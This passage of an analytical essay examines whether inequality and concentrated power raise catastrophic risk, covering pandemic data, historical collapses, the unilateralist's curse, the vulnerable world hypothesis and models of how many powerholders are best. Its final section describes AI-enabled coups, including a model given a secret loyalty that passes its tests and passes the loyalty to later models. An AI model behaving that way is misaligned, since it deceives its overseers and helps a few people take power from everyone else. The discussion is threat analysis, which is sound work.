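The Cato Institute suggests that any relationship over the whole pandemic is most likely negative, but its estimate is too uncertain to support that. It also criticises Ataguba and colleagues for not adjusting for obesity, vaccination or the age of the population. Adjusting for vaccination could be a mistake, because inequality may kill people partly by making them distrust vaccines. Age is a more serious omission, but leaving it out could hide harm from inequality as easily as exaggerate it, because many of the most unequal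 countries have young populations and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. Madden calculates that Chile's excess death rate would have been almost 50% higher if its population had been as old as Europe's.

Even with that adjustment, Madden found that a country's average income mattered far more than how it was shared. The rank correlation between excess deaths and income per person was −0.69. Slovakia had some of the most equal incomes in the world but a very high death rate, and formerly communist countries generally did worse than their levels of inequality would suggest. However, with a sample of only 32, a correlation would have to be about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

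Trust predicted Covid-19 deaths better than inequality did, at least early in the pandemic. In 35 countries up to November 2020, trust in government alone accounted for 22% of the variation in death rates, according to *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* Income inequality alone accounted for 14% and wealth inequality for 9%. Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found fewer deaths where people trusted one another more. This supports the idea that low trust leads to more deaths, but it doesn't show that inequality lowers trust. People can distrust their government for many other reasons, including having grown up under a dishonest one.

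The evidence is stronger for HIV. Ataguba and colleagues found that a Gini coefficient ten points higher was associated with about 88% more new infections the following year and more than twice as many AIDS deaths. HIV spreads slowly and is treatable, so a country's response over decades affects the outcome more than its response did in the first months of COVID-19. But the data include the same countries year after year, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Several of the worst-affected countries are neighbours in southern Africa, where generations of men left their families to work in distant mines. This migrant labour could have contributed to both income inequality and the spread of HIV.

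### Collapses in the distant past

Modern data contain no collapse of a whole civilisation, so some researchers look to history. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, does this in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Kemp told the *Guardian* that self-destruction is humanity's most likely future, as Carrington (2025) reports in *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*

The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025) summarises a talk in which Kemp set out the theory. Hunter-gatherers mostly lived as equals because anyone who disliked a would-be ruler could walk away. Farming changed this where people grew grains such as wheat or rice, which are easy to see, store and steal. Armed groups could then take a share of every harvest, and rivers, deserts or mountains kept farmers from leaving. Where people grew bananas or taro, which don't keep well, powerful elites rarely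 formed. The resulting states grew more unequal, spent their wealth on monuments and war, and became less able to survive a drought or an invasion. Kemp's examples include Cahokia, a large Native American city near modern St Louis, abandoned in the fourteenth century.

Kemp cites a review of 28 premodern states, which had reached on average 77% of the greatest inequality possible. To see what this means, suppose a tiny elite takes everything above what people need to stay alive. The highest possible Gini coefficient is then

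maximum Gini = 100 × (1 − subsistence income / average income)

If average income is twice subsistence, the maximum Gini coefficient is 50, and 77% of that is 38.5, almost exactly the Gini coefficient of the United States in 2017. But most people in the ancient state had barely enough to eat, so one bad harvest could kill them. Average income in the United States is many times subsistence, and most people have something to spare. The fragility of ancient states may therefore have come from poverty as much as from inequality.

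If most premodern states were about this unequal, inequality also can't explain why one collapsed and another lasted for centuries. Kemp reportedly argues that rising inequality underlies every major collapse. Testing that requires knowing how often inequality rose without a collapse. If it rose before 90% of collapses, but also during 90% of the centuries without a collapse, a rise in inequality wouldn't help predict one.

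According to Catholic Online's *A New ‘Goliath’ Rising?*, a review in the *Atlantic* criticised some of Kemp's generalisations as too sweeping but described the book's call for a fairer society as timely. Kemp concedes that most of the historical data concern wages rather than wealth, and that the fall of an empire affected people very differently from place to place. Some peasants were probably better off without a state that taxed them. Kemp thinks this would no longer be true, because people today depend on a global industrial system and have nowhere else to go.

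### Too many would-be leaders

The historian Peter Turchin offers a more specific theory, in which inequality leads to disorder by producing too many people who expect to belong to the elite, which he calls elite overproduction. When the rewards at the top grow, more families train their children to compete for them, but the number of top positions hardly changes. If the number of candidates for 100 posts rises by two thirds, from 120 to 200, the number who miss out rises fivefold, from 20 to 100. Some of these disappointed candidates, now with a grievance, may then lead a movement of people whose wages have stagnated. The Fairness Foundation reports that Kemp draws on this work and on similar research by Jack Goldstone.

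Turchin combines popular anger, competition within the elite and the government's financial trouble into an index:

political stress = popular anger × elite competition × fiscal distress

The index multiplies the three factors, so moderate trouble in all of them can produce more stress than severe trouble in one. If popular anger alone rises by half, stress also rises by half, but if all three factors rise by half, stress more than triples.

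In 2010, Turchin predicted that political instability in the United States and western Europe would increase over the next decade. In 2020, he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast and found that anti-government protests and riots had become more common. Turchin deserves credit for making the prediction in advance, but a single correct forecast of a broad trend is modest support for his theory. Social media and the 2008 financial crisis could also explain the protests, and riots are much less serious than a collapse.

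In a larger test, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin, compared 168 historical crises and found no typical one. Some ended in civil war and mass death, others in reform. Inequality and frustrated elites may make a crisis more likely without determining its severity, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

### Inclusive government in ancient disasters

In a 2018 study, the archaeologist Peter Peregrine started with 22 climate disasters and examined 33 ancient societies that went through them, so his sample was not limited to societies that collapsed. He compared each society before and after the disaster on measures such as population, health, conflict and settlement. Societies in which more people took part in government changed less. Strict social norms, which some researchers had expected to help people act together, did not give the same protection.

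This study is some of the best historical evidence on resilience, because Peregrine chose societies for the shocks they faced rather than for how they fared afterward. However, the sample is small, at 33 societies, and archaeologists have to infer political participation from remains such as palaces, plazas and tombs. The study also measured how widely people shared power rather than how widely they shared wealth.

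In a 2020 study of 30 premodern states, Richard Blanton and three co-authors found that well-governed states lasted somewhat longer than others but could collapse more severely. People had come to rely on these states' roads, markets and grain stores, and had less to fall back on when these failed. The researchers considered a state unusually well governed if its rulers provided public services, faced limits on their power and held officials to account. They looked closely at four such states that eventually failed: the Roman Empire, Ming China, Mughal India and the Republic of Venice. They trace the failures partly to leaders who abandoned the principles that had made people willing to pay taxes and cooperate.

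The two studies can both be right. An inclusive society may survive most droughts with little damage but suffer terribly in the rare case when its institutions fail. If it collapsed half as often as a despotic state but lost three times as many people each time, its average losses over time would be 50% higher. Nobody has estimated the real numbers, and four cases can't show how often such severe collapses happen. Three of the four also had emperors, so they are poor examples of equality. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that whatever makes disasters rarer also makes them milder.

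### A mathematical model of collapse

In 2014, Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published a model called HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, which newspapers reported as a scientific forecast of civilisation's collapse. It adapts the equations that biologists use for wolves and rabbits. People are the predators and nature is the prey, but people can also store what they take. The population consists of commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who do none and consume κ times as much each. While stores are plentiful, they change as follows:

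change in stores = commoners' output − s × (commoners + κ × elites)

where s is what one commoner consumes. Suppose 100 commoners each produce 1.2 units and consume 1. The 20 units left over can support 20 elites if κ is 1, but only two if κ is 10. When the elite grows beyond this, stores run down and the commoners starve first. The elites starve later, because nobody is left to feed them. In other runs, people use up nature itself, which can happen even when everyone consumes the same amount.

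The model shows that inequality could cause a collapse under certain assumptions. It isn't evidence that inequality has done so, because the harm follows from the assumption that elites consume a lot and contribute nothing. If elites in the model spent part of their share on irrigation, greater inequality might prevent a collapse instead. To get that evidence, someone would have to measure κ and the other quantities in real societies and check whether the model predicted which ones collapsed.

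### Causes that run both ways

Disasters also change how unequal a society is. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, workers in England could demand higher wages. A historian who measured inequality only after such events would wrongly conclude that equal societies suffer the most disasters. Recessions can increase inequality, because low-paid workers often lose their jobs first, and this makes it look as if inequality caused the slump.

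Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring inequality before the shock, as Madden did by using figures from 2019. That doesn't rule out a common cause. A colonial government that gave the best land to a few settlers and built few schools could leave a country with both unequal incomes and a weak state a century later. If people die in earthquakes because the state is weak, redistributing income would save few lives unless the government also paid for building inspectors and hospitals. Researchers could learn more by following countries whose income distribution changed while their institutions stayed much the same, but both usually change slowly, and large shocks are rare.

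## When more holders of power mean more danger

Unchecked rulers have presided over some of the worst famines and massacres, which is a good reason to share the power to govern. Sharing the power to cause harm is different. Suppose fifty laboratories could each make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the research is worth the risk. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

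chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is each laboratory's chance of making the mistake and n is the number of laboratories. With one laboratory the chance is 1%, and with fifty it is 39%.

### Averages, lone actors and vetoes

Spreading power among more people can make a society safer or more dangerous, depending on how their choices combine. When their choices are averaged, adding people narrows the range of outcomes. When each person can act alone, every extra person adds another chance of disaster. If several people must agree before acting, disaster is much rarer because several of them have to be wrong at once.

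For example, a law could forbid making the virus unless at least two of the fifty laboratories were in favour. The chance of disaster would then fall from 39% to 9%, or to 1.4% if the law required at least three.

Strict approval rules also block good actions. If all fifty laboratories had to approve a new vaccine, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 39% of the time.

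Shared mistakes make averaging less useful, but they reduce the danger from lone actors. If the fifty laboratories all relied on the same safety review, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of disaster would be 1% instead of 39%. A society whose members think very differently may therefore reach better compromises, but it is also more likely to contain someone who will try something everyone else considers reckless.

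### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple model to show that acting alone can be dangerous even when everybody means well. Several people can each start a project that would affect everyone. Each estimates its value to the world, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, it will still start if just one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

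"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead. If the project's true value is −1 and the countries' errors in estimating it are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one country deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four countries and 97% with twenty.

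A real example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The table shows how different rules would work for five people with the same errors, if the harmful project is worth −1 and the beneficial one +1.

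| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five can start it | 58% | 99.99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Letting one person decide is safer than letting each of the five act alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. But a majority vote does better than a single decider on both kinds of project. The curse is therefore a reason to decide together, and doesn't by itself support giving the decision to a sole ruler.

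The five people could also reduce the danger without talking to one another, by demanding more evidence before they act. If projects are worth nothing on average, and their values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them, two people should each act only when their own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. This works only if they know roughly how many others could act, and few people reason this way.

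The post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* describes fifteen scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own impressions, someone almost always publishes a harmful discovery. A careful scientist would reason that her decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and that their silence suggests their impressions were unfavourable. But if they are all staying silent because of this same reasoning, she learns nothing from their silence. In the post's solution, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that someone publishes a harmful discovery from 99% to 43%, but a beneficial one goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2%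 of the time.

History seems to offer many cases in which lone action did good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several people who defied authority or accepted opinion, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone action may have helped humanity overall, but reply that people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that past societies discouraged independent thinking so strongly that a bias towards action was useful. Their model also assumes that everyone wants the common good, which slaveholders did not, so Tubman is a poor test of it.

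Another of the post's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Petrov prevented a dangerous action, as a veto would, whereas the rabbits came from one man's freedom to start one. A society can welcome people like Petrov and still forbid people to release new organisms without permission.

Existing institutions often deal with the curse already. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing are meant to catch such problems. A market economy depends on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, because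 society has had little practice in preventing the harm. An example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The usual safety reviews were designed for ordinary experiments, but an escaped virus could affect the whole world.

### A world where anyone could destroy a city

The curse doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also considers people who want to cause destruction. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or moderately harmful, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, even a student could have built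 a bomb, and someone would eventually have used one to destroy a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes fundamentally. Devastation means killing at least 15% of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

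When many people can make a destructive weapon, someone is likely to use it even if very few people would. Suppose one person in a million would use it. If 100,000 people can make it, the chance that at least one of them uses it is about 10%. With a million people the chance is 63%, and with ten million somebody almost certainly will.

Reducing the number of people who would destroy civilisation may help less than one would expect. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Cutting that number to 4,000 would save civilisation only if devastating the world took more than 4,000 attackers but no more than 8,000. If a weapon required only ten attackers, the remaining 4,000 would still be more than enough. Since nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

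Dispersed power can also be dangerous even when only a few actors share it. If a new technology let whichever country struck first destroy its rival safely, two superpowers might go to war out of fear, even though neither wanted to. Disaster could also come from billions of people each doing a little damage for a small gain, as in an extreme form of global warming. Ordinary motives are enough to cause a disaster in both cases.

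Bostrom argues that a general defence would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above them. In one scenario in the paper, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers monitor the tags, and officers check when something looks suspicious. If this cost $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Bostrom warns that such surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion. A world government could also fall under the control of a harmful ideology or interest group and never allow people to try anything better.

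Giving one authority control over dangerous research brings back the danger of a sole ruler. In the example with fifty laboratories, a world authority that took over all the dangerous research would make people safer only if its own chance of causing an equally bad disaster were below 39%. The threshold would be lower if a disaster caused by the authority would be worse, for example because it meant permanent tyranny.

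However, a country can restrict who has dangerous equipment without concentrating the rest of its political power. In one of Bostrom's more modest proposals, a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Parliament, the courts and the press could still oversee those companies. This arrangement reduces the number of people who can make a virus and lets many people stop misuse of the equipment. It would not work against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, which is why Bostrom considers much more intrusive measures.

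Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that those measures could create more would-be destroyers. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavier policing could increase extremism, which would then seem to justify still heavier policing. Ćirković would prefer to work out in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, and to help extremists abandon their beliefs.

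A novel can illustrate this effect but can't show its size. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would also raise the risk only slightly, so repression would have to radicalise a great many people to outweigh effective policing. Ćirković's objection is stronger if the policing is only partly effective, because a country could then be repressed without being much safer.

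The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or other means. He also worries that thinking about unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Past data would be poor evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented yet, but the lack of an observed trend is a reason not to build a worldwide surveillance system based on a thought experiment.

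### Moral trade

The number of people with power could also affect how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines a "mostly-great future" as one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. A future could be far better than the present and still fall short of this, for example if people settled other planets but treated conscious machines as slaves.

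In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the Forethought series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a near-best future. A surprising number of early readers thought one would, because with enough reflection and good advice the dictator would work out what was right and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people with different starting points may reach different conclusions, and that many don't want to act on a moral theory at all. People also may not become much more generous as they grow richer. Billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

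They place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values exchange things that matter more to one side than to the other. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in return for Annie's promise not to drop litter, and both will then think the world is better.

Future societies might trade on a much larger scale. Suppose environmentalists care only about preserving the Earth, while utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible anywhere in the universe. If each group controlled half of the Earth and half of every galaxy, each would get about half of what it wanted. If they instead traded so that the environmentalists had the Earth and the utilitarians had everything else, both would get nearly all of it. A very small group could therefore achieve most of its aims if everyone else would lose little by giving up what it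 wanted.

Such deals could fail in several ways. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a forum post about the essay, raises the worry that several groups will want to use every available galaxy for incompatible purposes. Another worry is extortion, in which a group threatens to create something that others consider terrible unless the others hand over resources. Majority rule could also prevent trade if most people voted to ban something that a minority valued highly.

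Concentrated power is a further obstacle to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that when only a few people hold power, the correct moral views are less likely to have a supporter among them. The trade can't happen without a supporter who has something to offer.

### Does a smaller group only widen the spread?

A commenter called OscarD replied to the forum post that this argument was incomplete. If powerholders are a random sample of humanity, a small group is more likely to contain nobody with good values, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people with good values. The expected share of power held by people with good values is the same for any size of group, and only the spread around it changes.

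OscarD added that the wider spread is still bad if the value of the future is a concave function of the share of power in good hands, meaning that each increase in the share adds less value than the last. Moral trade makes this plausible, because people who control 1% of resources may be able to trade for much of what they want. If having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%, Jensen's inequality favours the larger group. MacAskill replied that this was the intended argument.

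Suppose one person in a hundred has good values, and the value of the future is the square root of the share of power that such people hold. Increasing their share from 1% to 10% then makes the future only about three times as good.

| Powerholders | Expected share in good hands | Average value if proportional to the share | Average value if it is the square root of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
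| 100 | 1% | 1% | 7.7% |
| A very large number | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The larger group's advantage depends on the minority's ability to trade. If the powerholders decided everything by majority vote, a large group in which 1% had good values would almost never choose well, whereas a sole ruler would have a 1% chance. When the majority takes everything, spreading power more widely can therefore reduce the chance of an excellent future.

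Moorhouse thought OscarD's reasoning sounded right, but added that moral views on which good things have diminishing value tend to be more sensitive to bad things. If some powerholders would create a great deal of suffering, adding more powerholders could increase the bad as well as the good. Moorhouse also suggested that larger groups might do better even without diminishing returns, because each person would have more potential trading partners, but had not worked this out in detail.

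### How many powerholders would be best?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* puts numbers on this trade-off. In its main model, powerful people bid for the resources of space in an auction. The model divides them into three types:

- "Bodhisattvas" are committed altruists, who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings.
- "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
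- "Easygoers" care about having a good society nearby and have little interest in distant galaxies.

Easygoers are by far the most common, and they bid mainly for the Milky Way and its neighbours. The altruists and rivals can then buy the rest cheaply and divide it between them. The model measures the value of the future by the altruists' part:

value of the future = altruists / (altruists + rivals)

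The future has zero value if there are no altruists, but it reaches its full value if there is one altruist and no rivals, even if that altruist is one of 10,000 powerholders. This is an extreme form of diminishing returns, because one person's small share of power produces nearly all the value.

If p is the proportion of altruists in the population, q is the proportion of rivals and N is the number of powerholders, the average value is

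p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is an altruist or a rival. It has the same form as the chance that at least one of fifty laboratories makes a mistake, except that each extra powerholder adds another chance of something good.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might set off a physical process that wrecks the universe, or start a race to claim space that wastes most of the resources there. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival.

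| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value if 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost nothing |

If there are no destroyers, adding powerholders raises the average value a great deal at first and then hardly at all. When some powerholders may be destroyers, the average value peaks at about 41% with roughly 15,000 powerholders and then falls. A group of a million would contain about ten destroyers on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 in 20,000.

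The article also considers that even if most people want vast resources for themselves, they might share a weaker wish, such as ending a disease, and agree to pay for it together. If each person values a pound spent on the shared goal at a thousandth of a pound spent on a private one, nobody will pay for it alone, but a deal among more than a thousand people benefits them all. Forethought guesses that this fraction is between one and a millionth, with each power of ten equally likely. On that guess, a thousand powerholders could fund half of such goals and a million could fund all of them.

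Diversity might also improve people's values. A sole ruler surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, and a few dozen powerful people who disagree would fix most of that problem. A larger group could include supporters of rare moral views that contain an important insight. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think most unusual moral visions are mistaken but a few may come to count as advances. Forethought expects the benefit of these rare views to level off at about 10,000 powerholders, since a group of that size would probably include somebody willing to have AI examine every known moral view.

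Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and adds that the true figure is probably higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups and similar seizures of power to select bad people. They also assume that, on the correct moral view, each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. If extra resources add less and less value, the case for diversity is probably stronger.

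### Problems with the estimate

The estimate depends on proportions that nobody has measured. Forethought's guesses for the proportion of committed altruists range from one person in four to one in a million. If altruists and rivals were each one in a hundred, and destroyers one in 100,000, the best number of powerholders in the main model would be about 380. If altruists and rivals were each one in a million, the best number would be about 91,000, and even then the average value would be only about 3%.

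The ratio of altruists to rivals matters just as much. If rivals were a hundred times as common as altruists, no number of powerholders could raise the average value above 1%. Someone who accepts the model could therefore still think that the number of powerholders hardly matters and that changing people's values matters a great deal.

The low value of large groups in the last column also depends entirely on assuming that one person could ruin everything. Forethought considers this rather unlikely, because other powerholders could foresee the danger and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a binding promise. With the proportions in the table, a million powerholders do better on average than 10,000 only if the chance that a single destroyer could succeed is below about 15%. Requiring several people to approve any dangerous action would make the larger group safer without removing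 anyone's share of power.

In the model, the future also can't be worse than an empty universe. A powerholder who enjoyed cruelty, or who carried out a threat to create suffering, could produce such a future. Adding powerholders would make it more likely that one of them was like this, but would also give others more chances to stop that person. Which effect is larger depends on more than the number of powerholders.

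Finally, the model assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the whole world. People who seize power together are usually much more alike. A hundred officers from the same army might have no greater variety of moral views than five strangers, so a coup by a small group could be even worse than the model suggests.

These results make extreme concentration look much worse than ordinary inequality. The richest 0.001% of the world's adults number fewer than 60,000. If they were a random sample of humanity and shared all power equally, a world they ran would score about 50% in the model without destroyers, the same as a world run by everybody. For a group of ten, the score would be 0.1%. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth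 inequality. But the very rich are not a random sample, and their fortunes differ so much that a few of them could have most of the influence.

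## How AI could concentrate power

Ten people can seize a government, but to run the country they need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decisions and workers to produce something they can tax. These people have some power to refuse, and they would lose much of it if AI could do their jobs.

### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the special forces they were relying on would not attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

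Coups don't always need many people. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours. Such small groups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, but they still need other people to run the country afterwards.

| People a ruler needs | How they can resist | What could weaken their resistance |
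|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire, or join a revolt | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Officials and judges | Delay, leak or refuse orders | AI that drafts rules and decides cases |
| Workers | Strike | AI and robots that keep production going |
| Taxpayers | Demand a say in return for paying | Revenue from a few AI companies |

An army of people is also hard to misuse because its members can make different choices. Suppose a coup fails if any one of twenty commanders refuses to take part, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The coup then has a 12% chance of success. If copies of a single AI model replaced all twenty commanders, and the model also had a 10% chance of refusing, the coup would have a 90% chance of success, because every copy would make the same choice.

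Dependence on ordinary people has also given governments a reason to treat them well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) attributes the welfare state to fear of socialist revolution after industrialisation. If elites no longer needed workers or feared revolts, Carvalho argues, they would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

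AI may not replace all these groups at once. It can already do a lot of office work, while robots that could patrol a city are much harder to build. A government with automated tax offices and human police would still depend on the police.

### Seizure of power by a small group

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could replace the human supporters a coup has always needed. The plotters might be a head of state and a few officials, or the executives of an AI company. With enough AI workers, a small group could attempt something as large as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, without having to persuade anyone else that it was a good idea.

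The plotters would need control of military AI systems. A government might build these systems to obey the head of state even when his orders were illegal. Someone at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally and passed its tests but would help that person seize power. Because companies use existing models to help develop new ones, such a model might pass its loyalty on to later models, including some that an army bought. A country or company with a large lead in hacking might also break into other people's military systems and take them over.

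None of this has happened, and coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. Researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these objectives as basic and easy to detect so far. Plotters would also have to trust the AI, because giving it an army with no human soldiers to restrain it would be very risky for them too if it had aims of its own. The best reason to take the danger seriously is military competition, which could push countries to use autonomous weapons before testing them properly.

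A successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. They would have a realistic chance of dominating the world only if that country was already very powerful and well ahead in AI.

### Ownership of automated labour

A small group could also gain power legally, by owning the machines that do most of the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel illustrate this with hammers. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and workers become more valuable. If hammers could swing themselves, extra ones would stay useful and their owners would take a growing share of income.

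Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 5% more equipment per worker when σ is 0.5 and about 20% more when σ is 2. If σ is constant and firms pay for labour and capital according to what each adds to output,

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

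Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. The effect on capital's share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The share falls to 6% if σ is 0.5, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises to 68% if σ is 2. Most historical estimates of σ are below 1. Trammell and Patel expect that advanced AI and robotics will push σ above 1 and that capital's share will eventually approach 100%.

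Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital, or more so. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth and apparently well over 90 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014. Small differences in returns would also compound. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew 30% a year and the other 25%, the first would be seven times as large after fifty years.

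Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect inequality to rise, because everyone has one brain but people can accumulate and inherit any amount of capital. In their framework, each income source's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its share of income, much like each decider's contribution in the averaging formula. Doubling capital's share from 40% to 80% therefore quadruples the direct contribution of unequal capital.

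Carvalho describes how this could turn into political power. Competition with other countries might lead governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help those companies buy up energy, transport and other industries. They could then threaten to cut a whole country off from technology it needed, as a satellite company can already do to an army. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. He also warns that people might stop learning skills that AI had made unprofitable, causing human productivity to collapse and preventing the expected economic boom.

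At the extreme, one company or country might outgrow the rest of the world combined. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour. A company that earned a tenth of that by selling AI labour would have more than seven times the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue in 80,000 Hours' figures. A country that started with 60% of world output and grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 10% would have 99% after about 25 years. But it would have to keep others from copying its technology and give up much of its trade with them throughout, which makes this outcome much less likely.

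The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share would approach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that people invest only while the return covers both their impatience and the equipment's loss of value. If investors want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year as better models appear, new machines must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Faster progress makes workers easier to replace, but it also raises this required return because machines become obsolete sooner. If returns fall below the required level, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital's share is 70% or 80%.

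This disagreement matters more for wages than for power. Capital could receive all the income without making anyone dominant if every citizen owned an equal part of the country's capital and had an equal say in how to use it. But three companies controlling technology everyone else needed could be dangerously powerful even if workers still received 30% of income.

### Gradual loss of citizens' influence

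Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Companies that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that let AI decide. Governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. As AI companies paid a larger share of taxes, ministers would have more reason to please them and less reason to invest in citizens. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still.

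Elections might continue, but if AI systems advised politicians on which laws to pass, wrote the laws and carried them out, voters would find it hard to understand what their government was doing, let alone change it. People might be much richer than today and still have little say in government. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Power might also pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to a few people.

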